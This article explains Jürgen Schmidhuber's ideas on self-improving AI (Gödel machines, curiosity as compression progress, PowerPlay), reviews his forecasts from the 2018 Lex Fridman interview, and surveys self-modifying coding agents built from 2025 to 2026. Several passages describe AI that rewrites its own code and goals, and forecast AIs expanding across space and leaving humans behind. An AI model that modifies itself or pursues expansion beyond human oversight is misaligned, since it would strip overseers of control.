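# Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2018 Lex Fridman interview on self-improving AI: what he forecast and how it has fared

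## The ideas behind the interview, 1987 to 2018

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist born in Munich in 1963, is best known for long short-term memory (LSTM), a neural network with a built-in memory that he developed with his student Sepp Hochreiter. By 2018 billions of devices used LSTM for speech recognition, translation and other tasks, and Schmidhuber was co-director of IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory. Lex Fridman interviewed him as part of an MIT course on artificial general intelligence, and the 80-minute conversation, *Juergen Schmidhuber*, came out on 23 December 2018 as episode 11 of the Lex Fridman Podcast. Much of it is about Schmidhuber's designs for machines that improve the way they learn and choose their own problems. His forecasts that AIs would overtake people and spread into space grew out of those designs.

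### Learning to learn

As a boy, Schmidhuber wanted to be a physicist. He told Fridman that he then realised he could try to build a machine that would become a much better physicist than he could. Such a machine would need to improve its own learning algorithm as well as its answers, and his 1987 diploma thesis was a first attempt at one. *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987* (Schmidhuber, 2026) describes how the thesis started from genetic programming, which breeds computer programs by varying the more successful ones and discarding the rest. The thesis applied this method to itself, so that a level above the ordinary programs evolved better ways of breeding programs, a further level evolved better ways of doing that, and so on. Schmidhuber credits the mathematician I. J. Good with the older idea of an "intelligence explosion" through machines that improve themselves, but points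 out that Good had no algorithm for it. Schmidhuber had very little computing power to run his own algorithms, since by his estimate it cost about a hundred million times more in 1987 than in 2026.

By 2018 other researchers were using the word "meta-learning" for something much less ambitious than what Schmidhuber meant by it, and he explained the difference in the interview with an example. A network has already learned to classify the pictures in 100 image databases. When a new database arrives, a programmer can retrain only the network's top layer. The network learns the new task very quickly because its lower layers already encode a lot about images. Schmidhuber calls this transfer learning. A human wrote the procedure that adjusts the network's weights, and that procedure stays the same from one database to the next.

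In Schmidhuber's strict sense of meta-learning, a system can inspect its own learning algorithm, change any part of it, observe how the change affects its later learning, and use the result to make the next change. Tuning a few settings, such as a mutation rate, doesn't qualify.

Such a system needs a way to tell good changes to its own learning from bad ones. In the 1990s, Schmidhuber proposed the "success-story algorithm", which paused a learner from time to time, reviewed its whole history, and undid any self-modification that had not been followed by a lasting rise in the rate of reward. It worked in experiments, but it judged changes only by past results, and a change it kept may still be far from the best one available.

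### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines* (2003), Schmidhuber replaced measurement with proof. A Gödel machine is a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 built mathematical formulas that refer to themselves.

The program starts with a problem solver and a proof searcher, which run side by side. The problem solver, which the paper labels e(1), deals with the outside world from the start and can be any existing learning algorithm, however mediocre. A rewrite may replace either part.

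The machine needs axioms to prove anything about itself, and its initial code contains them. Some describe the hardware. One of Schmidhuber's examples states that the counter pointing to the next instruction goes up by one at each step unless a certain bit signals a jump. Other axioms cover rewards and costs, whatever the designer knows about the environment, the rules of arithmetic and probability, and the initial contents of memory, which include the program itself. A program can contain a complete description of itself, just as a program can be written to print its own source code.

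A further axiom fixes the goal, in the form of a utility function. Schmidhuber's standard choice is expected future reward:

u = E[ r(now) + r(now + 1) + … + r(T) ]

Here r is the reward at each time step, T is the end of the machine's life, and E is the expected value, given what the axioms allow the environment to do. The utility function also accounts for the reward the machine might have earned in the time it spends on proofs.

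The proof searcher then runs through small programs that write proofs line by line. These programs can add an axiom, apply a rule of inference, or record something the machine has just read from its own memory. They have no instruction for adding an arbitrary statement, so an invalid step can't get in. Each small program also proposes a rewrite. The search ends, for the time being, when one of them proves a statement of this form:

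u(switch to the rewrite at time t) > u(keep the present code at time t)

The machine then makes the switch, provided that time t hasn't already passed.

Schmidhuber's main theorem rules out the possibility that a program following this rule, which takes the first improvement it can prove, will settle for a small improvement and miss a much larger one. The right-hand side of the inequality is the value of keeping the present code and continuing to search, so it already includes every better rewrite that the search might find later. If a far better rewrite were a few minutes away, waiting would be worth more than switching, so the inequality would be false and a machine with consistent axioms could not prove it. The left-hand side, the value of switching, also includes all the later self-changes that the switch makes possible. A single proof therefore covers the improvement, the improvement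 of the improver, and whatever comes after, which removes the need for the stack of levels in the 1987 thesis.

Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite "globally optimal", meaning that, given a utility function, a set of axioms and a proof searcher, switching now is better than waiting. The theorem does not show that the new program is the best possible one. The machine also doesn't have to calculate the value of either option exactly. To justify making one of its subroutines twice as fast, it only has to show that the gain over a lifetime outweighs the small loss from making the change. It could even rewrite its own goal, but only if the new goal is provably better by the standard of the old one.

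The machine will never make some improvements because it can't prove that they are useful. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove, and "this rewrite is useful" may be one of them. Schmidhuber concedes that one can construct environments in which the machine could never prove any rewrite useful. A real machine also has limited memory and a limited lifetime, so it can't use an improvement whose proof exceeds either limit. He plays this down, writing that where no proof exists, "humans cannot do much either." But engineers routinely adopt unproven changes because they test well, and his own success-story algorithm did the same. The self-improving programs of the 2020s went back to testing.

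### Universal solvers and their constant

The limit on time turned out to matter more than the limits of logic. In the interview, Schmidhuber explained why, using a related invention by Marcus Hutter, a colleague in his laboratory. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes a single program that solves any precisely stated problem almost as fast as the fastest method that can be proved correct, even if nobody has found that method yet.

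It does this by running three processes at once. The first, with 10% of the computing time, lists all possible proofs and picks out those showing that some program solves the problem within some time limit. The second, also with 10%, calculates those time limits for the given case. The third gets the remaining 80% and runs whichever program currently has the lowest limit, first for one step, then for two, four, eight and so on, until a program finishes. If the best provable method has a time limit of t steps, Hutter's program needs at most about 5t steps, plus a usually minor term for calculating the limit and a constant for finding the proof. The constant depends on the method and its proof, not on the size of the case.

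Schmidhuber illustrated this with the travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through n cities that visits none of them twice. He said that if some method solves it in n^5 steps, Hutter's program would also solve it in n^5 steps, plus the constant. (He left out the factor of five, which makes little difference here.) But a guaranteed method that fast would settle the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) still listed that as unsolved on 28 November 2026. On the same day, Basu and Sabin (2026) reported rumours of unpublished AI results, but no public solution, in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*.

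Grant him the n^5 method anyway, and assume a constant of 10^40 steps.

| Cities | Steps for the task (n^5) | Constant | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10^10 | 10^40 | constant 10^30 times larger |
| 1 million | 10^30 | 10^40 | constant 10^10 times larger |
| 100 million (10^8) | 10^40 | 10^40 | equal |
| 10 billion | 10^50 | 10^40 | task 10^10 times larger |

A computer that performs 10^18 steps a second would finish the 100-city task itself in ten billionths of a second, but the constant would add about 300 trillion years. The two terms become equal only at 100 million cities, and beyond that the constant soon stops mattering.

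10^40 is a low estimate for the constant. In Hutter's analysis, the constant roughly doubles with every extra bit in the length of the proof. If we take his formula at face value and ignore a further unspecified factor, 10^40 steps is enough for a proof of about 113 bits, or 14 typed characters, which is too short for any proof about a travelling-salesman program. Schmidhuber estimated that the slowdown in such methods is typically far more than 10^1000. With a constant of 10^1000, the two terms would be equal at 10^200 cities, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

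So Schmidhuber meant it literally when he told Fridman that "we already have a universal problem solver", and he immediately added that it wasn't practical. Whatever the constant is, it stops mattering once problems are large enough. Only finitely many problem sizes fall below that point, so in that sense almost all problems are large, and Hutter's program handles almost all of them about as well as any program could. But every problem people have ever wanted to solve is small. Hutter acknowledged this too, writing that the constant "somewhat spoils" the practical use of his algorithm.

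Schmidhuber designed the Gödel machine partly to get rid of the huge constant in Hutter's method. Hutter's proof searcher can never change, whereas a Gödel machine can rewrite its own and so, in principle, shrink the constant. But the original searcher has to find the first rewrite. This takes the running time of the right proof-writing program divided by the probability that the searcher initially assigns to that program. In Schmidhuber's example of such a probability, each extra instruction divides it by the number of instructions available. With ten available, a program of 40 instructions has a probability of 10^-40, so finding the first rewrite takes 10^40 times the program's running time, a factor comparable to the constant the machine was meant to remove.

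For everyday work, Schmidhuber's group used recurrent neural networks such as LSTM, trained by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights in whatever direction reduces its errors. Nobody can prove that this finds the best solution. He told Fridman that it worked better than any competing method, but that he didn't consider the matter settled.

### Compression progress and world models

A universal solver works only on problems it is given. Schmidhuber also wanted machines that would look for things to learn on their own, so he used compression progress to measure what is worth learning.

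"The history of science is a history of compression progress," Schmidhuber said on the Lex Fridman Podcast. Kepler noticed that a long list of planetary positions lay roughly on ellipses, which let him describe them far more briefly. Newton's law of gravity covered both the planets and falling apples. Einstein's general relativity accounted for most of the small deviations that Newton's law left unexplained. A video of falling apples can be compressed on the same principle. Storing every pixel takes a lot of space, but once a viewer sees that all the apples accelerate in the same way, the first two frames largely predict the third, and only the prediction errors need storing.

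Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, turns this into a reward for a learning system:

reward = (bits needed with the old model) − (bits needed with the new model)

Both models have to describe the same data, which is everything the system has observed so far. The count also includes the length of the model itself, because otherwise a system could "explain" its data by memorising them.

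Suppose a set of observations takes 1,000 bits to store. The system finds a regularity, and the regularity together with the remaining exceptions takes 400 bits. The reward is the 600 bits saved. If the system returns to the same data the next day, they still take 400 bits, so the reward is zero. The reward is also zero for 1,000 bits of pure noise, however long the system processes them, because there is no regularity to shorten the description. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) uses two similar cases, a camera in a dark room, where the input is perfectly predictable, and a camera in front of a screen full of static, where it is perfectly unpredictable. The system has nothing more to learn from either.

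His 1990 systems earned reward in proportion to their prediction errors, on the mistaken assumption that a large error meant there was something to learn. Static on a screen always produces large errors, so such a system could end up watching it forever. In 1991 he changed the reward from the size of the error to the improvement in prediction. The 2010 paper illustrates the difference with a world of red and blue boxes. Each red box holds a new pattern that is easy to learn, and each blue box holds noise. A system rewarded for improvement only has to learn to open the next red box.

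What counts as noise depends on the learner. The digits of pi look random under any simple statistical test, yet a very short program computes all of them. A learner that can't find such a program will treat the digits as noise and stop studying them.

The part that improves is a world model, a learned predictor of what will happen if the system takes a given action. Schmidhuber's designs since 1990 have paired a world model with a controller, a second network that chooses the actions. An early controller had to reach a charging station before its battery ran out, without hitting obstacles. At first he had the controller plan by running the model forward millisecond by millisecond. This is slow because there are so many possible futures, and it works only if the model is very good. From 2015 he let the controller learn which parts of the model to consult and when to ignore it altogether.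 His designs also reward the controller for curiosity. He told Fridman that the model starts out stupid, so the controller should earn reward for experiments whose results improve it.

Schmidhuber accepts that a sufficiently general reward-seeking system would eventually discover for itself that exploring is useful. He still argues for building curiosity in because of the constant, since discovering this from scratch could take an enormous amount of computation. Evolution built curiosity into babies, so they don't have to discover it. His argument assumes that understanding the world better can only help. In the 2008 paper he explicitly ignores the possibility that curiosity might "kill the cat", though ten years later he told Fridman that evolution had weeded out the overly curious.

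The idea has some support as engineering. In his group's experiments between 1991 and 2002, curiosity rewards also sped up learning on ordinary tasks. The experiments used rough approximations of the measure, because rechecking both models against a system's entire history takes longer as the history grows. He also presents the idea as a theory of human curiosity, art and humour, but the evidence for that is weaker. His evidence in 2008 included a study of human visual attention by Baldi and Itti, which supported a related measure, and the grin he noticed on his own face in the mirror while learning to juggle. He proposed controlled experiments to test the rest. The assessment in *Transforming Exploratory Creativity with DeLeNoX* (2021) seems about right. The paper, which describes a program that invents spaceship shapes along similar lines, calls the theory "ambitious and influential" and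 grants it explanatory power "at least under certain circumstances".

### PowerPlay

Compression progress rewards a system for what it discovers but doesn't give it a definite list of problems to solve. Schmidhuber (2011) set out to generate such a list in *POWERPLAY*. Computer science usually starts with a problem and searches for a solution, whereas PowerPlay searches for both at once by trying pairs, each consisting of a new task and a change to the problem solver.

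If a solver can already do 100 tasks, for example, PowerPlay searches for a new task paired with a changed version of the solver. It accepts a pair only if the old solver fails at the new task and the changed solver can do all 101. PowerPlay takes the first qualifying pair it can find and check, which favours tasks that are short to describe and quick to verify. The search then starts again from the changed solver. In the interview, Schmidhuber summarised the rule by saying that the next problem should be the easiest one that goes beyond what the system already knows.

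PowerPlay bans forgetting because training a neural network on a new task can wreck an old skill. Enforcing the ban can take much of the computing time, since a naive version would retest every earlier skill after every change. If the solver consists of separate modules, PowerPlay needs to retest only the skills that a change could have affected. Because its search favours changes it can check quickly, it tends to choose ones that affect few skills. The paper also describes a less strict version that allows a skill to get worse as long as average performance on the old tasks doesn't fall.

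A new task may also be to do an old one with less time or memory. Early tasks can be as trivial as copying an input to an output. A task no longer counts as new once the solver can do it without being changed further.

Fridman asked whether such a system might get stuck like an academic who spends a career on small questions. Schmidhuber said no, because every new task must by definition lie beyond what the current solver can do, and he compared each one to a new axiom that a mathematician adds to a formal system. This answers only half of the question, because PowerPlay can't repeat itself but could still add trivial novelties for ever, and its selection rule doesn't test whether a problem matters. The 2011 paper addresses a version of this difficulty by suggesting a minimum size for gains in efficiency, so that the system doesn't fill its time with tiny ones. It also allows people to add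 tasks of their own. Schmidhuber calls it a "biologically inspired hope" that the self-chosen tasks will make the tasks people add easier, and he bases this hope on the way infants seem to reuse what they have learned through play.

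## What Schmidhuber forecast in December 2018

Schmidhuber made most of his forecasts in the last 25 minutes of the Lex Fridman interview, and he didn't give a year for any of them. He spoke of the "not so distant future", "the next few decades" and, at the longest, multiples of the age of the universe. Some are still specific enough to check because he described what the machines would do.

### Machines that act in the physical world

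Schmidhuber said that AI in 2018 mostly observed patterns passively and predicted them. Big companies used it on smartphones to sell advertising, a business he put at one or two per cent of the world economy. He expected the next wave to be about "machines that shape the data through their own actions" and to affect a much larger part of the economy. A machine that acts changes what it observes next, so a fixed collection of examples isn't enough to teach it. His answer was reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things out and earns rewards for good results.

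Schmidhuber already had a small example from his company NNAISENSE, which had worked with Audi on model cars that learned to park without a teacher, using cameras and laser sensors. The cars earned a reward for parking and received a pain signal when they hit something. This showed that the method could work on real hardware, but success at parking is easy to measure, and a model car can hit things many times without doing much harm.

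Next, he expected something much harder, "little robots that learn like kids". He imagined teaching one to assemble a smartphone using a slab of plastic and a screwdriver, correcting it with "not like that, like that". The robot would have only what it saw and heard to go on, with no sensor glove to record the teacher's movements and no target signals for its motors. Since its hands would differ from a person's, it would have to work out for itself how to get the same result. It would also have to learn that the sounds coming from the teacher's mouth were useful hints. After the robot had found faster ways of doing the job, Schmidhuber would stop the learning algorithm, make a million copies of the robot and sell them.

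That is a fairly strict test. To pass, a robot must learn an unfamiliar assembly job from an ordinary person's demonstration and spoken instructions, then improve on what it was shown. Even a deft robot fails if it needs engineers to steer it by remote control through thousands of examples. Schmidhuber said such robots would change almost all production "to the extent that this works economically and cheaply". He admitted that none of this was possible yet, but said "we already see how we are going to get there". He set no deadline, so there is no date by which the forecast will have failed.

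The broader claim about the next wave is easier to satisfy, because a program that runs other software and learns from the results also shapes its data through its own actions, without acting on the physical world. But Schmidhuber was talking about cars and factories, so it is fairer to judge him on the physical version. He described that version as still to come in Sakana AI's *The Next Frontier* (2026), which announced his appointment as the Tokyo company's chief scientific adviser.

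Fridman asked whether good simulators would be the key to progress over the next decade or two. Schmidhuber didn't think so. Researchers tended to train machines in physics simulations, he said, but babies have no physics engine and instead learn a world model that is wrong in many details but captures what matters for getting things done. He said this kind of learning had been the future 30 years ago and "it's still the future". If capable robots turn out to learn mainly in hand-written simulators, he will have been wrong about the method, even if he was right that such robots would be built.

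He said it was easy to say which jobs machines would take but hard to predict the new ones. He pointed to Japan, Korea, Germany and Switzerland, which had many robots and low unemployment. He expected people to keep inventing jobs, mostly ones that involve dealing with other people and aren't strictly necessary for survival.

### A short program and a missing theory

Earlier in the conversation, Fridman brought up Schmidhuber's view that a few lines of pseudocode, an informal outline of a program, would be enough to describe a generally intelligent system. Schmidhuber stood by it, saying that the universal problem solvers take only a few lines and the most successful recurrent networks take five. In an earlier interview, BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he suggested that ten lines could describe everything a continually self-improving system needs, and called the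 field "rather close to the final solution".

Fridman objected that such lines rest on many layers of abstraction. Schmidhuber agreed that people first had to invent things such as matrix multiplication and calculus. The forecast is hard to refute because a program's length depends on how much its language already provides. A line count also leaves out what a network has learned, which can take billions of numbers to store. A reasonable test is whether one short learning procedure produces most of a system's abilities or engineers have to write separate parts for separate skills.

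He also believed that somebody would find a new theory of the best way to solve problems with limited resources, and that it might need only "a few little tiny twists" on existing work. The universal solvers are optimal only if one ignores an enormous constant, and the practical methods of 2018 had, in his words, "very little theory" behind them. This forecast could fail even if AI succeeds, because a system may solve almost everything people give it while nobody can show that it makes close to the best use of its computing time.

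When Fridman asked what was left for older, logic-based AI, Schmidhuber named theorem proving. He said the best theorem provers "today are not neural networks" but logic programs, which were better at proving theorems than most first-year mathematics students. He favoured learning for driving a car or recognising pedestrians. He was describing 2018 and didn't predict that logic programs would stay ahead, so his remark would not be wrong if a neural network later overtook them.

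### Better than people within a few decades

Schmidhuber told Fridman he would be surprised if "within the next few decades" there were no AIs "truly smart in every single way" and better than people at solving problems in almost every important way. "Almost" allows a few exceptions, but an AI that outdid people at desk work and couldn't do simple physical tasks, such as clearing a table, would not meet this description. He gave no probability, and he added "or something like that" after "decades".

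He had been more definite twelve years earlier. In a conference paper about the following 25 years, Schmidhuber (2006) predicted that by 2031 artificial problem solvers would outdo "most if not all humans in many domains of commercial interest". He called this a trivial prediction because so many experts would agree with it.

The same paper contains a much bolder idea, that history itself might converge around 2040. Schmidhuber called the end point Ω and measured back from it in lifetimes of 80 years, halving the distance at each step:

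| Time before Ω | Approximate date, if Ω is 2040 | What he placed there |
|---|---|---|
| 2^9 lifetimes | 39,000 BC | modern humans spread out from Africa |
| 2^7 lifetimes | 8200 BC | agriculture |
| 2^2 lifetimes | 1720 | the Enlightenment and the first steam engines |
| 1 lifetime | 1960 | spacecraft and commercial computers |
| 1/4 lifetime | 2020 | many computers with more raw power than a brain |
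| 1/8 lifetime | 2030 | a question about Gödel machines |

Schmidhuber left open whether practical Gödel machines would start a runaway evolution of self-improving "superminds" by 2040, his date for Ω. He also told readers to be sceptical of his list of historical events, for two reasons. He was born in 1963, wanted to witness Ω and didn't expect to live long past 2040, which might have biased him. History books may also give equal space to ever longer periods as they go further back, which would make events seem to speed up towards the present in any century. There is very little support for the 2040 date, because this second doubt is serious and he allowed each date on the list an error of about 10 per cent. For the oldest date that is 4,000 years, and it isn't hard to find something important in a window that wide.

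His estimates of hardware progress give a better reason for expecting AI in the middle of the century, though he lowered them over time. In 2006 he estimated that computers were getting about 1,000 times faster per decade. By 2017 he was using a factor of ten every five years, or 100 per decade. A millionfold improvement takes 20 years at the first rate and 30 at the second. He wrote in *Falling Walls*, a 2017 essay for Scientific American, that the largest LSTM networks had about a billion connections. Another 25 years at the slower rate would multiply that by 100,000, giving cheap networks as large as the human cortex in the early 2040s. This calculation covers only size, and how well such a network would think depends on the algorithm and on what it learns from.

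For the last step he relied on an analogy with evolution. ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit* (2017), the live captions of a United Nations meeting that June, records him saying that evolution took about 3.5 billion years to produce a small monkey, but only a few tens of millions more to produce human intelligence. By this analogy, human-level AI would soon follow monkey-level AI. The argument assumes that engineers will meet the difficulties in the same order as evolution did, and he gave no reason why they should.

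Journalists sometimes gave firmer dates than he had. In a December 2017 interview with The Hindu, *AIs won’t really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), he said he'd be very surprised if there were no AIs smarter than people "within a few decades". The summary above the interview changed this to the next two decades.

### Into space

Schmidhuber expected these AIs to leave Earth because they would need matter and energy to compute and to build more robots, and almost all of both is elsewhere. He said the rest of the solar system gets two billion times as much sunlight as Earth. He expected AIs to notice this, as people already have, and to build robot factories that could copy themselves. He found it inconceivable that they wouldn't expand. He described "trillions of different types of AIs", with no single AI in charge, competing in niches that would form and disappear quickly,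 and travelling by radio from senders to receivers.

He called the present age of the universe, 13.8 billion years, one eon, and said that AIs would fill the entire visible universe within a few eons. He also said that the speed of light would limit them. These two statements conflict because the universe's expansion is accelerating, and most of the galaxies visible today are so far away that nothing sent from here now could ever reach them. His 2017 essay uses the more careful phrase "reachable universe".

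Schmidhuber gave no starting date for any of this in the interview, but he had given some before. Futurism's *AI Will Colonize the Galaxy by the 2050s* quotes a 2016 talk in which he predicted trillions of robot factories in the asteroid belt in 2050. The headline is wrong, because in the next sentence he said colonising the galaxy would take AIs a few million years more. At the United Nations meeting he said the expansion was "going to start in this century", according to TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017), whose text is cleaner than the captions. Axios' *Computers to be smarter than man by 2050 says AI expert* (2017) reported an interview with the Guardian in which another scientist compared his promises to the hype about the Segway scooter.

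| Forecast | AIs overtake people | Expansion into space |
|---|---|---|
| Talk, 2016 | not in the quoted passage | robot factories by 2050, galaxy a few million years later |
| Guardian, April 2017 | by 2050 | galaxy in a couple of million years |
| United Nations, June 2017 | within the next few decades | starts this century, galaxy within a few hundred thousand years |
| Fridman, December 2018 | within the next few decades | no start date, visible universe within a few eons |

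The dates for overtaking people agree well enough, but the dates for the galaxy vary by a factor of about ten. The far edge of the Milky Way is roughly 75,000 light years away. AIs would have to spread at a quarter of the speed of light to get there in 300,000 years, but at only about 4 per cent of it to get there in two million. Radio is no help until there are receivers at the other end, and according to the essay, putting them in place "will take considerable time". He didn't explain the change in dates, so the numbers are probably best read as illustrations. Of all his claims about space, only the robot factories of 2050 and a start this century can be proved wrong within a human lifetime, and he repeated neither to Fridman.

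### Protection through lack of interest

Fridman mentioned that Elon Musk and the computer scientist Stuart Russell worried about existential risk, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. He then asked whether superintelligent systems might swallow up human civilisation. Schmidhuber said perhaps not, but that he would be surprised if humans were "the last step in the evolution of the universe". He gave no probability of catastrophe in the interview.

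He based his view that AIs would leave people alone on compression progress. He expected curious AIs to be fascinated at first by life and by their own origins in human civilisation, and to want to understand both completely. Once they did, they would have nothing left to learn about either and would lose interest "like anybody who loses interest in things he understands". Other AIs would then be their most interesting source of information. He concluded that, "at least in the long run", there seemed to be "some sort of protection through lack of interest on the other side".

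He didn't say how long the early fascination would last, or what AIs might do to people in the meantime. At the United Nations he had suggested that in the early period people could reward robots for doing right and punish them for doing wrong, as they do with children, although nobody could prove that it would always work. AIs harming people in the next few decades wouldn't contradict what he told Fridman. The forecast would fail only if AIs that already understood life stayed interested in people, or lost interest and destroyed them anyway.

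Fridman made the interview's memorable comparison with ants. He recalled a comment of Schmidhuber's that AIs would mostly deal with each other, as ants do, and would have little to do with humans. In the BCG interview, Schmidhuber had instead compared how AIs would treat humans to how humans treat ants. He said humans aren't very interested in ants and don't kill them merely for being less clever, and added that all the world's ants together still weigh about as much as all its people. He made the same point about frogs to The Hindu, but conceded there that humans had accidentally exterminated a lot of species. He didn't mention those extinctions to Fridman.

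Fridman also asked how anyone could tell whether such intelligences were already out there. If AIs spread as reliably as Schmidhuber thinks, some older civilisation's AIs should have done so by now. As a boy, he wondered whether the great voids between clusters of galaxies were regions where AIs were using all the starlight, until he learned that gravity explains the voids. Later he considered whether dark matter might be civilisations too efficient to waste any light, but that wouldn't explain why our own galaxy, which must also contain a lot of dark matter, still has visible stars. He now thinks it plausible that humans are the first, at least within a few hundred million light years. We would expect an empty sky if he is right, but also if AIs like these hardly ever arise or don't spread when they do. He didn't discuss either of those possibilities.

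He said that being first would make humanity much more important, because a nuclear war here might then affect the development of the whole universe. Nuclear war was the only danger he named. He had also raised it at the United Nations, where he said he had no doubt that AIs would become smarter than people "unless we mess it up through a nuclear war or something".

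## Self-improving and curious AI in practice, 2019 to 2026

Schmidhuber expected AI to move on from passive prediction to machines that act in the physical world. Instead, the first big success after 2018 came from passive prediction on a much larger scale. OpenAI and other companies trained ever larger language models to predict the next piece of text, and ChatGPT brought them to the general public in late 2022.

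Machines that act did follow, but in software. *When AI builds itself*, an essay the AI company Anthropic published in June 2026, describes how this changed the company's own work. Until 2023 its staff wrote code by hand. Then they began copying short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 they used coding agents, which are language models with tools to read, write and run software. By mid-2026 these agents were running code and handing hours of work to other agents. A coding agent runs a program, sees what happens and tries again, so it shapes its own data in roughly the way Schmidhuber described. Software was probably an easier place to start than a factory, because a failed program costs almost nothing and a computer can often check the result.

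Robots have progressed more slowly. Google DeepMind's March 2025 model, Gemini Robotics, let robots follow instructions in everyday language and learn some short new tasks from at most 100 demonstrations. But people gave those demonstrations by remotely steering the robot's arms, and Schmidhuber's smartphone-assembling robot is supposed to do without such help. He evidently didn't think robots had reached that point by the summer of 2026. Schlak (2026), in the Der Spiegel article *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, quotes him as saying things will become exciting when AI "leaves the world behind the screens". In September, Sakana AI said it was developing world models that would simulate the physical results of an action before a machine carried it out. This fits his 2018 view that robots should learn their own model of the world, but the company gave no results.

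### Testing instead of proof

The original Gödel machine may rewrite its code only after proving that the rewrite is useful. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) consider such proofs impossible in practice for modern AI systems. For example, a new testing tool may not help a coding agent, because a tool that suits one model can confuse another. The researchers therefore replaced the proof with a test.

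Their system starts with one simple coding agent, made up of a language model, a tool for running commands and a tool for viewing and editing files. The agent's own code is a Python project, so improving itself is just another programming job. Each round has four steps:

1. The search picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. A high score raises an agent's chances and a large number of offspring lowers them, but the chance never falls to zero.
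2. The parent goes through the logs of its own test results and proposes one new feature.
3. It writes that feature into its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive and attempts 50 more. On one of the two benchmarks, the strongest agents go on to a total of 200.

An agent that scores worse than its parent can stay in the archive. This matters because a system that relies on tests has no guarantee against settling for a small improvement and missing a larger one. In one run, two of the best agent's ancestors, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their own parents.

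Zhang and colleagues ran the search for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of repairs to real Python projects, and Polyglot covers several programming languages. They also tested whether the best agents still did well with a different language model or on the other benchmark.

| Test | Starting agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Full Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
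| SWE-bench, with the model o3-mini swapped in | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped in | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot, using the agent from the SWE-bench search | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, using the agent from the Polyglot search | 20.0% | 24.5% |

A good engineer might have thought of the changes behind these gains. The agents learned to view part of a file instead of all of it, replace a particular piece of text, and make several attempts at a task, with a model choosing the best.

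Some of the gain is luck, because the top scorer was picked from dozens of candidates. The best Polyglot agent solved 38.0% of the 50 tasks used during the search but only 30.7% of the full benchmark. The SWE-bench result probably has some of the same bias. Luck can't easily explain why an agent developed on one benchmark doubled the starting score on the other, though the gain in the opposite direction was small.

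Zhang and colleagues also tested two reduced versions of the system, and both performed worse than the full one. In the first, the original agent did all the editing, so the agents could get better at programming but the editor could not improve. Its early gains soon tapered off. The second had no archive and always modified the latest working agent, so one bad change made later progress harder. The first comparison is better evidence for self-improvement, because it suggests that the later agents had also become better at improving agents.

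The system couldn't change its underlying language model or the rules for keeping the archive and choosing parents. A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks, and the computing was expensive. The resulting agent roughly matched the best hand-designed open-source agent but fell short of the best commercial ones.

### Improving the search and the editor

The Darwin Gödel Machine rests on the assumption that an agent that is better at programming tasks is also better at improving itself. Schmidhuber and colleagues at KAUST, the Saudi university where he works, questioned this in their Huxley-Gödel Machine paper. A high-scoring agent may have poor descendants, so they judge each agent by its descendants' results as well as its own.

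Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, set out how this works. For each agent, the search counts the successes s and the failures f of that agent and all its descendants. It then draws a random number from a distribution whose average is

(s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

and branches from the agent with the highest draw. Suppose agent A solved 6 of its 10 tasks, but its descendants solved only 10 of 40. Agent B solved 5 of 10, and its descendants solved 26 of 40. A has the better score of its own, but its family's average is 17/52, or about 0.33, against 32/52, or about 0.62, for B's. The search will usually branch from B. The random draw still gives families with few results a chance, since their numbers vary more.

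Liu and colleagues kept most of this search but changed the evidence an agent has when it edits itself. In the two earlier systems, an edit responds to one failed attempt at one task. The Mendel Gödel Machine can also compare an agent's attempts at two different tasks, which helps to separate a recurring weakness from a one-off mistake, or compare its attempt at a task with one by an agent from another branch. With a fairly small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, this raised the Polyglot score from 50.8% to 93.3% without changing the model. The resulting code scored 96.9% when moved to a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But people had fixed the three kinds of edit and the odds of using each, so the agents could not change these.

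In 2026, Hyperagents made the procedure for modifying agents editable as well, and Yu, Gong and colleagues (2026) built on the same idea in *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*. They used two agents to design optimisation methods, which are programs that search for the best solution to a numerical problem. One agent rewrites the method, and the other rewrites both agents' instructions. Starting from a deliberately naive method, the pair found versions that beat the best human-made ones in the comparison. The loop that chose which earlier version to build on and scored the result did not change.

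Zhou's *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a stack of levels similar to the one in Schmidhuber's 1987 thesis. The lowest level plays text-based games, a second level rewrites the first, and a third rewrites the strategy of the second. The third level's code is frozen, and all three levels use the same unchanging language model. Progress rose by 39 percentage points on one set of moderately difficult games and by 15 to 33 points on three others. Progress didn't improve on NetHack, a much harder game. Zhou blames the limits of the model and a lack of useful feedback, since a system can't select better versions of itself if every version gets almost the same low score.

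Zhou also cites a 2026 evaluation in which Wang and colleagues found that automatically rewriting the code around a model can overfit badly, and may do no better than giving the unmodified agent extra computing time for its attempts. The large gains on coding benchmarks are real, but a fair comparison has to give the unmodified agent the same computing time.

### How much AI contributes to building AI

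AI companies don't have to leave the model frozen, because they train new ones, and they have increasingly handed parts of that work to their existing models. Anthropic reported in its June essay that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had in 2021 to 2025. That figure measures the amount of code, which can grow faster than the company's progress.

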